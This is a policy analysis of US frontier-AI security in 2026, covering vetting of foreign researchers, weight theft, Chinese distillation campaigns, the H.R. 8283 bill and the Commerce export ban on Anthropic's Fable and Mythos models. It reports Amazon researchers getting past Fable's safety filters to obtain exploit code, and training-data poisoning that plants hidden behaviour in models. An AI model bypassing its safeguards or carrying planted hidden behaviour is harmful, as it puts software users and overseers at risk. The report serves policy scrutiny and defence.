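The citizenship rule matters because so many AI researchers come from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. These figures cover universities as well as companies and do not show citizenship. Some of the researchers from China have since become American citizens, so the share who could not get a clearance is smaller than the share who came from abroad. Losing those who could not get one would still seriously hurt a lab.

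The argument for exclusion has some merit, because the Chinese government can pressure people through relatives in China, and a 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A lab cannot easily tell which employees are under pressure.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 are foreign nationals, and that four of the 400 are passing secrets to China. Excluding all 400 would stop the four, but the lab would also lose 396 honest researchers. A vetting process that caught three of the four and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the honest foreign nationals would miss one spy and flag about 20 honest researchers.

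| Policy | Spies stopped | Honest researchers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude all foreign nationals | 4 | 396 |
| Vet them and exclude those flagged | 3 | About 20 |

Exclusion stops one more spy than vetting, but the lab loses about 376 more honest researchers. That could be reasonable for a team of ten people who can copy the weights, because the lab could fill those jobs with others, but it would be very hard to justify for the whole research staff. About 20 of the 23 people that vetting flags are innocent. Neither policy does anything about American citizens who sell secrets.

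Excluded researchers may also take their skills to China. Opponents of exclusion often cite Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who came to the United States in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and worked on American military projects during the Second World War. In 1950 the government accused him of being a communist and withdrew his clearance. It restricted his movements until 1955, partly because of what he knew, then let him leave for China. He went on to lead the development of China's missile and space programmes. Dan Kimball, who was under secretary of the Navy in 1950, later called the government's treatment of Qian the stupidest thing the country had ever done.

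Qian's case shows how much damage a government can do by driving out one person, but it is an extreme example. China had very few people with his training in 1955, whereas it now educates many AI researchers at home. Keeping someone away from a model's weights is also far milder than what officials did to Qian, and many of those affected would move to other work in the United States. The comparison is strongest as an argument against a broad ban, which would push out many capable people at once and leave them little reason to stay.

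Suspicion can do harm even without a ban. During Trump's first term the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. According to The Wire China, it included mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022. In one case the government accused Anming Hu, a professor in Tennessee, of hiding his ties to a Chinese university from NASA. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* reports that the judge acquitted him and found no evidence that he had intended to deceive the agency. A vetting scheme for labs could repeat these mistakes if officials treated ties to China as evidence of guilt.

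Feith's list of things for labs to watch avoids that mistake. It includes undisclosed affiliations, unusual activity and the use of privileged access, but not nationality. Ding would have raised concerns on at least the first two. Feith also wants security measures to protect civil liberties and openness, and counts the country's ability to attract talent among its main strengths.

Clearing a few security employees at each lab costs little and would be worth doing even if the threat is smaller than feared. Vetting the people who can reach the weights is also reasonable. The case for clearing every researcher is much weaker, especially because that requirement would exclude the foreign staff who help give American labs their lead.

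### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, is the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China. On 30 September 2026 he wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to Alper's Reuters report *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at model weights illegally, and for details of the companies' defences. He warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead with a single click.

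The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. Khanna's letters were only requests, because a member of the minority party cannot issue a subpoena on his own.

Alper notes that there are few known cases of malicious actors stealing model weights. The best-known losses of weights were leaks rather than break-ins by a foreign intelligence service. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online after the company had shared it with approved researchers, and in 2024 an employee of a customer leaked an older model from the French company Mistral. Gladstone's claim that China has penetrated all the frontier labs relies heavily on unnamed sources.

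The lack of public reports of stolen model weights is some evidence that such thefts are rare, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the public would be to hear about one. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that China has stolen a frontier model's weights. The table shows how likely they should think it is after hearing of no such theft.

| Chance that a theft would have become public | Probability of a theft, given that none has |
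|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 43 per cent |

In the last row, for example, the probability of a theft that stayed hidden is 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.375, and the probability of no theft is 0.5. These add up to 0.875, of which the hidden theft makes up 43 per cent.

The lower rows are more realistic for a theft by a skilled state. The lab would first have to notice the theft, and RAND found that most advanced intruders go undetected for years. Someone would then have to tell the public, but OpenAI kept its 2023 break-in quiet for more than a year, and an intelligence agency that discovered a theft might classify the information to protect its source. If labs noticed half of all thefts and the public heard about half of those, the chance of disclosure would be 25 per cent, so the lack of a public report would be only weak evidence that no theft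 had happened.

If a Chinese company sold access to a stolen model, outsiders might notice that its answers resembled the original's. But distillation can produce a similar resemblance, so they would struggle to tell it from theft. A spy agency could also run the model in private.

Companies also have more reason to disclose distillation than the theft of their weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly accused Chinese firms of distilling their models, which puts the blame on a rival, whereas a lab that disclosed stolen weights would be admitting that its own security had failed. The many reports of distillation and the few reports of stolen weights therefore partly reflect what companies are willing to announce.

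Some evidence may not be public. The House Homeland Security Committee attached a classified annex to its joint report of November 2026. The public findings mention capabilities extracted from American models but do not mention stolen weights. Because the investigation was mainly about the spread of Chinese open models, that omission is little evidence that no weights were stolen.

Khanna's questions could help if the companies answer them fully. A list of known attempts would leave out any attack a lab missed, so a short list could mean that few people had tried or that the lab was not looking closely. To tell the difference, Congress would also need to know which systems each lab monitors, how long it keeps its records, and whether outside testers managed to copy files unnoticed.

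## Distillation becomes a federal matter (2026)

Warnings about stolen weights had led to a vague promise of collaboration with the labs and an order for the NSA to write guidance. The federal government acted faster on distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's outputs. Between February and September 2026, the White House promised to share intelligence about it, a House committee voted unanimously for a bill to punish it, and three agencies publicly named six Chinese companies. One likely reason is that the labs could measure the copying and identify who was doing it, which nobody had managed to do for stolen weights.

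### The labs accuse Chinese companies

On 12 February OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models. OpenAI said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions by sending requests through third parties, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. DeepSeek had not publicly responded when that article appeared in April.

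Anthropic published a more detailed account on 23 February. It had counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that this came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank. That is roughly 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives these totals if the exchanges were of similar length:

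| Company | Exchanges Anthropic counted | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |

For comparison, DeepSeek is thought to have used about 6.4 billion tokens in one stage of training its best-known model, R1, to imitate good solutions. CNAS claims that even a third of the total would exceed this "by orders of magnitude", but a third is about 8 to 21 times as much. The companies also did not take equal shares, and DeepSeek's was probably less than 6.4 billion tokens. But Anthropic could count only the copying it detected on its own service, so the true totals may be much higher.

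On 6 April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would share information about Chinese copying through the Frontier Model Forum, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). A company that spots a suspicious pattern alerts the others. A copier can spread its requests across several labs, and across cloud companies that offer the labs' models, so that each sees only some of the requests. Cloud companies are a particular gap in detection. Amazon, for example, promises its cloud customers not to share their inputs and outputs with the companies whose models they use, which may prevent Anthropic from noticing someone copying Claude there.

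Antitrust law limited the sharing. In 2014 the government had advised that rivals could safely exchange technical details about attackers, but that assurance did not cover information that might reveal business details or affect prices. Evidence of distillation is largely about customers and how much they use a model, so it is closer to that exception than the address of a hacker's server would be. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, had heard in private conversations that company lawyers were advising restraint. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, asked the Justice Department to state what the companies may share. The government had not yet set up its own planned channel, the AI-ISAC, and FDD notes that a senior CISA official said in February that there was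 no timeline for doing so.

### What the White House promised

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memorandum known as NSTM-4. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes its commitments. The administration would:

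- tell American AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale unauthorised distillation, including who was involved and what tactics they used;
- help the companies coordinate their defences with one another;
- work with industry on best practices for detecting and countering the copying;
- "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

The first three are close to what Anthropic and OpenAI had requested in 2025. None of the four obliges a lab to do anything, and the promise to explore measures does not commit the government to taking any. Kratsios announced no sanctions that day, and the memo was a policy statement rather than a binding rule. The memo came three weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, so it may also have been meant for use in negotiations. The day after Kratsios signed it, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats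 to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

The accusations grew over the summer. In June Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba's Qwen lab had carried out the "largest known distillation attack" against it (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". A day later Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its new Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

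### The September advisory

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI added their own findings to the labs' reports. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered or helped with the copying.

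The agencies say the companies reach American models through the labs' own interfaces, cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries that hide where requests come from. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and say it significantly reduces the time and money needed to train a frontier model.

Some of the advisory's details are wrong or badly worded. The agencies say DeepSeek copied a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek launched R1 in January 2025 and later updated both R1 and V3. Those updates might explain why the newer American models are listed, but not why the copying is dated to before their release. These discrepancies don't clear DeepSeek, but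 they are a reason not to treat every claim in the advisory as established fact.

The agencies recommend that American AI companies take three steps:

1. Watch for suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately runs at its maximum allowance.
2. Subtly change the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the copied data is worth less.
3. Share intelligence across labs, cloud companies and resellers.

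The advice to change answers could hurt customers. Toner warns that many measures against distillation will probably also flag legitimate activity. If a lab with 10 million accounts wrongly flagged one honest account in every thousand, about 10,000 honest customers would get worse answers without knowing it, so they could not complain. A lab could reduce the harm by asking flagged customers for identification before degrading their answers. Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute and former State Department adviser, wants the labs to verify customers. He calls their interfaces "embarrassingly porous" and thinks sanctions should only back up the labs' own defences.

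### How much of China's progress is copied?

The advisory's claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development is disputed. Toner told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the only, or even the main, reason Chinese companies can follow American ones so closely. It can speed up or replace only some stages of training. Fedasiuk attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change DeepSeek itself made in how it trained the model, and expects that ending the copying would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

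Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, infers a larger role for distillation from the timing. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, argues that repeated copying explains such a steady gap better than independent work does. But Chinese labs that read published research, hired experienced people and worked with fewer chips could also stay a fairly constant distance behind, so the steady gap does little to show how much distillation contributes.

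CNAS argues more convincingly that Chinese AI companies, which are competent, well funded and in fierce competition, would be unlikely to put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This shows that MiniMax valued the outputs highly, but not how much they improved its models.

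To measure how much distillation contributes, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. They have neither the model nor the data, and CNAS estimates that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS thinks the existing evidence is enough for the government to act on. That is reasonable for measures that impose little burden, such as warnings, but more burdensome ones need better evidence.

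### Is it theft?

Officials and campaigners routinely describe distillation as theft. If the courts or Congress agreed, prosecutors could use the laws against economic espionage, and labs might gain new rights over their models' outputs. Sokhansanj (2026) reviews the possible legal grounds in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* and finds none that fits well.

- **Copyright.** It protects a lab's software code, which the copier never sees. Text written by a machine has no human author, so the answers are generally not protected.
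- **Patents.** Collecting a model's answers does not by itself use a patented method, and the labs have not claimed that it does.
- **Trade secrets.** The owner must make reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, but a lab sells its model's ordinary answers to anyone with an account.
- **Contract.** Distillation often breaks a lab's terms of service. But if every such breach counted as theft, the word would have no clear limit.

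Fedasiuk thinks trade secret law fits better than this suggests. Customers have to log in, pay and stay within usage limits, so access is not really public. He says the secret is the model's overall behaviour, which becomes visible only across millions of conversations, rather than any single answer. A federal appeals court has allowed a somewhat similar claim to go ahead, over the mass collection of insurance quotes from a website, but Sokhansanj points out that the case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. Another difficulty for Fedasiuk's argument is that the lab's business is selling access to the model's behaviour. Under current law, Sokhansanj probably has the better case.

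Critics add that the labs are poorly placed to complain, since Anthropic trained on pirated books. Fedasiuk replies that authors sued Anthropic in an American court and won a $1.5 billion settlement, whereas no court will make Moonshot pay. This is a fair argument for government action, but it does not settle whether distillation is theft.

Despite their disagreement, both writers would target fraud. A company may break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, if it uses false identities or returns under another name after a lab cuts it off. Breaking the terms of service is generally not enough, because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that the law covers access to information someone is not allowed to see, not misuse of information they are allowed to see. Kratsios also distinguishes covert copying from the legitimate distillation he considers vital to open models.

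### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

On 15 April two Republicans, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would punish foreign companies for distillation without settling whether distillation is theft. It defines a "model extraction attack" as using a closed American model's capabilities, without authorisation, to build or improve another model. The copier must also have evaded access controls, used false credentials or broken terms that forbid such use.

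Any one of these is enough. A foreign company could therefore commit an "attack" under its own name, with no deception, by breaking a lab's terms. This goes beyond the fraud that Sokhansanj and Fedasiuk want to target, and lets the labs widen the offence by rewriting their contracts. Officials could infer the purpose from circumstances such as the number of requests, coordination between accounts, and timing that matches the development of a new model.

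As introduced, the bill would work as follows:

1. Within 180 days, the State Department and other agencies identify the foreign companies that have copied American models and those that supply them with fraudulent accounts. They also look for help from foreign governments.
2. The Commerce Department reports the findings to Congress within 210 days, then updates the report every year for three years.
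3. The State Department publishes an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those responsible.
4. A committee of agencies votes on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to them. This applies to attacks after the first assessment, and can extend to subsidiaries.
5. The president may freeze offenders' property in the United States and prohibit Americans from doing business with them.

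The sanctions are optional. Just Security regards this as an advantage, because the president could offer to withhold them if a company stopped copying. The government could also publish names and do nothing more, though being on the list would still embarrass a company trying to win Western customers.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) gave technical assistance on the bill, which usually means helping congressional staff with drafting or expertise. FAI reports his help alongside the committee's vote, but does not explain his reasons or say which provisions he worked on. That quarter he also co-wrote an article with Samuel Hammond supporting another export-control bill, the MATCH Act. King was willing to help with a law against Chinese copying, but his role does not show whether he considers distillation theft or would accept rules for American labs.

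H.R. 8283 contains no such rules. A lab could choose whether to report an attack or consult with officials, and the government could not publish the lab's confidential information without permission. The bill as introduced would not require any lab to verify its customers or improve its defences. It covers only foreign offenders, so an American company that copied a rival's model would not be penalised under it. As a domestic example, Sokhansanj notes that Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models.

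The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which covers the committee's amended version, finds that the bill would also impose costs on other American businesses. They would have to watch for and block transactions with sanctioned firms, and would lose business that is now legal. The office expected this private-sector mandate to affect few people and to cost far less than $214 million a year, the threshold for a major mandate.

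That estimate might be too low if the president blocked all dealings with a company such as Alibaba or Moonshot. Cloud providers would have to screen customers more carefully, and some American products depend on Chinese models. Airbnb has used Alibaba's models in customer support, and the makers of the Cursor coding tool built their main model on one from Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

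The bill would cost the government itself only $35 million over 2026–2031. Sella Nevo's programme of hardened facilities would cost tens of billions, which helps explain why Congress found distillation easier to take up. The amended bill would also require Commerce to send the labs information about threats, whereas the original only gave the labs a channel for reporting to Commerce.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the amended bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, but there is little sign of progress since. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass it. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists four bills whose provisions lawmakers were trying to add to the defence bill at the end of November. All four concern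 chip exports, and H.R. 8283 is not among them. If H.R. 8283 does not become law before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, a newer and milder bipartisan bill introduced on 22 October, would have NIST work with companies to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for stopping them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

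### A wider campaign, and a mandate for the labs

Mahmood sees distillation as one part of a Chinese campaign to steal and sabotage American AI. On 16 April he published his report for the America First Policy Institute and testified to the House Select Committee on China. Besides distillation, he describes the theft of weights and trade secrets, possible sabotage, and early steps toward state control of China's AI industry. He suggests that state control could help China pool its scarce chips and coordinate its labs with its hackers.

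Mahmood's evidence is stronger for distillation than for theft. The labs and federal agencies have documented extensive distillation. For theft, he relies partly on Gladstone AI's unnamed insiders and partly on the Linwei Ding case, in which he says Chinese intelligence officers were involved. He wrote that before the judge overturned Ding's espionage convictions.

The concern about sabotage is that China could plant harmful material in an American model's training data, which may create hidden behaviour that is hard to find or remove. Mahmood cites a Western researcher who did this to DeepSeek's R1 at almost no cost, and an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to corrupt a model. Neither example involves China attacking an American lab, but both show that such an attack is possible.

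Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, his testimony, gives Congress these main options:

| Proposal | Who would carry it out | What it would require of labs |
|---|---|---|
| A task force against distillation, to share intelligence and best practices | NSA, with CAISI and other agencies | Nothing |
| Test attacks on labs, covering theft and sabotage | NSA | Nothing; labs could decline |
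| Minimum security standards, possibly with reporting of attempted break-ins by states | Pentagon | Compliance by all large developers |
| Protection for staff who report security flaws | Congress | No retaliation against them |
| A formal intelligence estimate of Chinese AI | Director of National Intelligence | Nothing |
| $50 million to $100 million a year for CAISI | Congress | Nothing |

The security standards would be mandatory. The 2026 defence act already requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI, but it sets no deadline and covers only the Pentagon's contractors. Mahmood suggests extending the standards to every American frontier lab. Like Tim Fist, he thinks the labs have too little incentive of their own to pay for security. A rule that binds them all would address this better than H.R. 8283, which would let each lab keep spending as little as before.

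Standards for the whole lab would also answer one of Toner's objections to a narrow focus on distillation, that it could divert staff from more serious threats. A lab might, for example, move people from detecting Chinese hackers who use its models to detecting distillation. Shortly before she testified, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. Stricter control of chatbot accounts would not have stopped that theft. Toner prefers measures that work against several threats at once, such as sharing intelligence, vetting the people with access to the most sensitive secrets, and pressing the labs to improve their cybersecurity.

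## Security powers are used on the labs themselves (2026)

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to let foreigners use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use them. Anthropic, which had asked Washington in 2025 for help against foreign spies, shut off both models for everyone for 18 days. Ten days before the ban, President Trump had set up a voluntary review of powerful models and ruled out using the review to license them.

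### Eighteen days without Fable

The two models, released on 9 June, were versions of the same system. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with filters that blocked requests for help with hacking, but also blocked many harmless requests. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing software flaws. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said that the government had worked with Anthropic to test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

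Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, then found a way past the filters. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon alerted the government, according to a person close to the White House cited in Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix the problem.

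Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on a Friday. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic now needed a licence to give access to foreign nationals in any country, including its own foreign employees. Because it could not check users' nationality in real time, it cut off everyone.

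The rule was a poor screen for spies among Anthropic's staff. It applied only to people who were neither American citizens nor lawful permanent residents, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. It would have let Linwei Ding, a permanent resident who took Google's AI documents, keep using the models, while barring an honest engineer on a temporary work visa.

### Why did the government act?

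Three explanations for the order emerged within days.

| Reason | Who gave it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign military intelligence might use the models | Lutnick, in his letter | He gave no details, and he restricted users in every country |
| Fable's filters had a hole | Sacks | Other public models could do the same things |
| A China-linked group may already have reached Mythos | An unnamed source, to Semafor | No public evidence shows that it happened |

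Anthropic's tests weaken the second reason. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model the company tried could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the hole in Fable's filters would have given Chinese intelligence nothing it could not already get from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders agreed with it. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said he had seen no evidence that Amazon got Fable to do anything that older models would refuse or fail to do. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter he organised asking the government to lift the restrictions.

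The third reason is the closest to espionage, but it has the least public support. Later reports pointed to SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, which Anthropic had added to Project Glasswing in early June. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which relays reporting by *Wired*, the White House asked Anthropic to remove the company, and Anthropic did so at once. Nobody had threatened export controls yet. SK Telecom had seven employees in China. It denies having Chinese ties, though its parent, SK Group, has major business interests there, as The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* notes.

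Officials may have been reacting to Anthropic's conduct as much as to SK Telecom. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that Anthropic had added organisations to its access list without promptly telling the authorities, who lost trust in its management. This helps explain the order, but it doesn't show that anyone in China used Mythos, and none of the three explanations involves stolen weights.

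Some people suspected that the June order was politically motivated. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute. Stamos thought officials had either overreacted to something they did not fully understand or found an excuse to punish a company they disliked. The public record does not show which explanation is correct.

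### Is answering a question an export?

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce tell a company it needs a licence because a product might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first power before.

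Neither power clearly covers a chatbot's answers. When a user abroad asks a question, the model stays on the company's servers and only the reply is sent. Commerce said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce the authority that Lutnick apparently assumed he had. The regulation on military intelligence also applies only to particular countries, but Lutnick applied it worldwide.

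Commerce's best reply may be that a foreign lab can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, a process called distillation, so access to the model is a little like possession of the technology. Anthropic itself has often warned about such copying. The Harvard Law Review essay finds the argument weak because the export rules do not treat showing a foreigner a finished program as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from the program to its source code.

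Even so, this argument should worry labs that want Washington to treat distillation as theft, because the more a model's answers count as the model itself, the stronger the government's claim to decide who may read them.

The law is clearer on model weights. Someone who handles them directly has the technology itself, so Commerce could more plausibly require a licence for a foreign researcher who works with them than for a foreign customer. A rule requiring security clearances would often exclude the same researchers.

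On 18 June members of the House wrote to ask Commerce whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after that. The withdrawal ended the emergency but did not stop Commerce from using the same theory against another model.

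### What Anthropic agreed to

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

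As its side of the settlement, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models", according to a letter from Lutnick quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

Anthropic's more detailed commitments said it would give agencies expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would also assign staff to work with government testers, provide computing power, and let officials see its threat intelligence reports before publication. Some of this continued earlier work, but in 2025 Anthropic had mainly asked the government for intelligence, and it was now promising to share more of its own.

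The government also asked OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed and first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI could in principle have refused, but a rival had lost its best product in an evening two weeks earlier, so it is hard to regard OpenAI's compliance as purely voluntary.

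Stamos expected the episode to hurt American companies abroad. He argued that foreign customers could no longer count on an American model staying available, so they would want an open-weight backup. On 16 June, while Fable was offline, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that Stamos rated only slightly behind Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on many tasks. Such damage should concern writers who want American AI to beat China's.

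### What the executive order does about theft

Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after shelving an earlier version. Before the first draft appeared in May, some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up something milder:

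1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the NSA then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

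The 30 days therefore precede a limited release, which may come well before the public release. Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details.

Trump added that nothing in this section of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. That limit applies only to the section itself, so it did not prevent Lutnick from demanding a licence under export law ten days later. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it creates lasting institutions. TechTarget (2026) questions whether the review will stay voluntary for companies that want federal contracts.

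Theft by adversaries appears only once, in a general statement of policy about protecting American ingenuity and intellectual property. None of the tasks that follow requires an agency to protect a lab from spies. Most involve defending government networks and critical infrastructure such as hospitals, banks and utilities. A Treasury-led clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, which might help labs along with everyone else. Trump also told prosecutors to prioritise people who use AI to break into computers. That would cover someone who used AI to break into a lab's computers, but not an employee who stole its documents.

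The order's most concrete protection for developers' secrets is that the government's access during the review must meet requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Labs need these safeguards because joining the review gives outsiders access to an unreleased model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

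NSPM-11, a memorandum that Trump issued on 5 June, comes closer to what the labs had asked for. According to the same analysis, it directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. This could include information sharing, joint testing and technical support. Trump also told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The NSA could end up protecting a lab while also testing and buying its models.

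### Ball's warning about secret tests

Dean Ball discussed the order on a podcast that June, shortly before he left the Foundation for American Innovation for OpenAI. The voluntary 30-day review alarmed him more than the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic did, according to The Cognitive Revolution's notes and transcript of the interview, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

Ball objects to the secrecy and to the people in charge. The AI Action Plan, which he drafted, gave CAISI the lead in working with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Under the June order, the NSA decides which models to cover, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only consulted. Ball fears that intelligence agencies will test models the public does not know exist, against standards nobody may disclose.

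He argues that a society learns to live with a new technology through many people trying things at once. A small circle of officials making the decisions would know less than everyone else combined, and their policies would fail more easily. He also thinks a government monopoly on frontier AI could have "very scary outcomes" for civil liberties, whoever is president. He speaks more favourably of open oversight, such as the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois, and of independent organisations that verify what companies do.

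A 30-day window falls far short of a monopoly, because developers can decline to take part, and those that do take part still own their models and can sell them afterwards. Ball's fear would become realistic if agencies extended the window, or if labs kept their strongest models for internal use and showed them only to officials. He expects more of the important decisions to be made before any public release.

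The Pentagon dispute supports his concern, because a government customer punished a supplier that limited how the military could use its product. Ball said he would have resigned over it had he still been in the administration. But he also noted that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, kept its contract with Anthropic and reportedly respected the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

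Ball's argument suits his new employer, which faces the same review. But he was also defending Anthropic, one of his employer's main rivals, against the shutdown. He thought the government had acted out of a mixture of real security concern, politics and ignorance of frontier AI.
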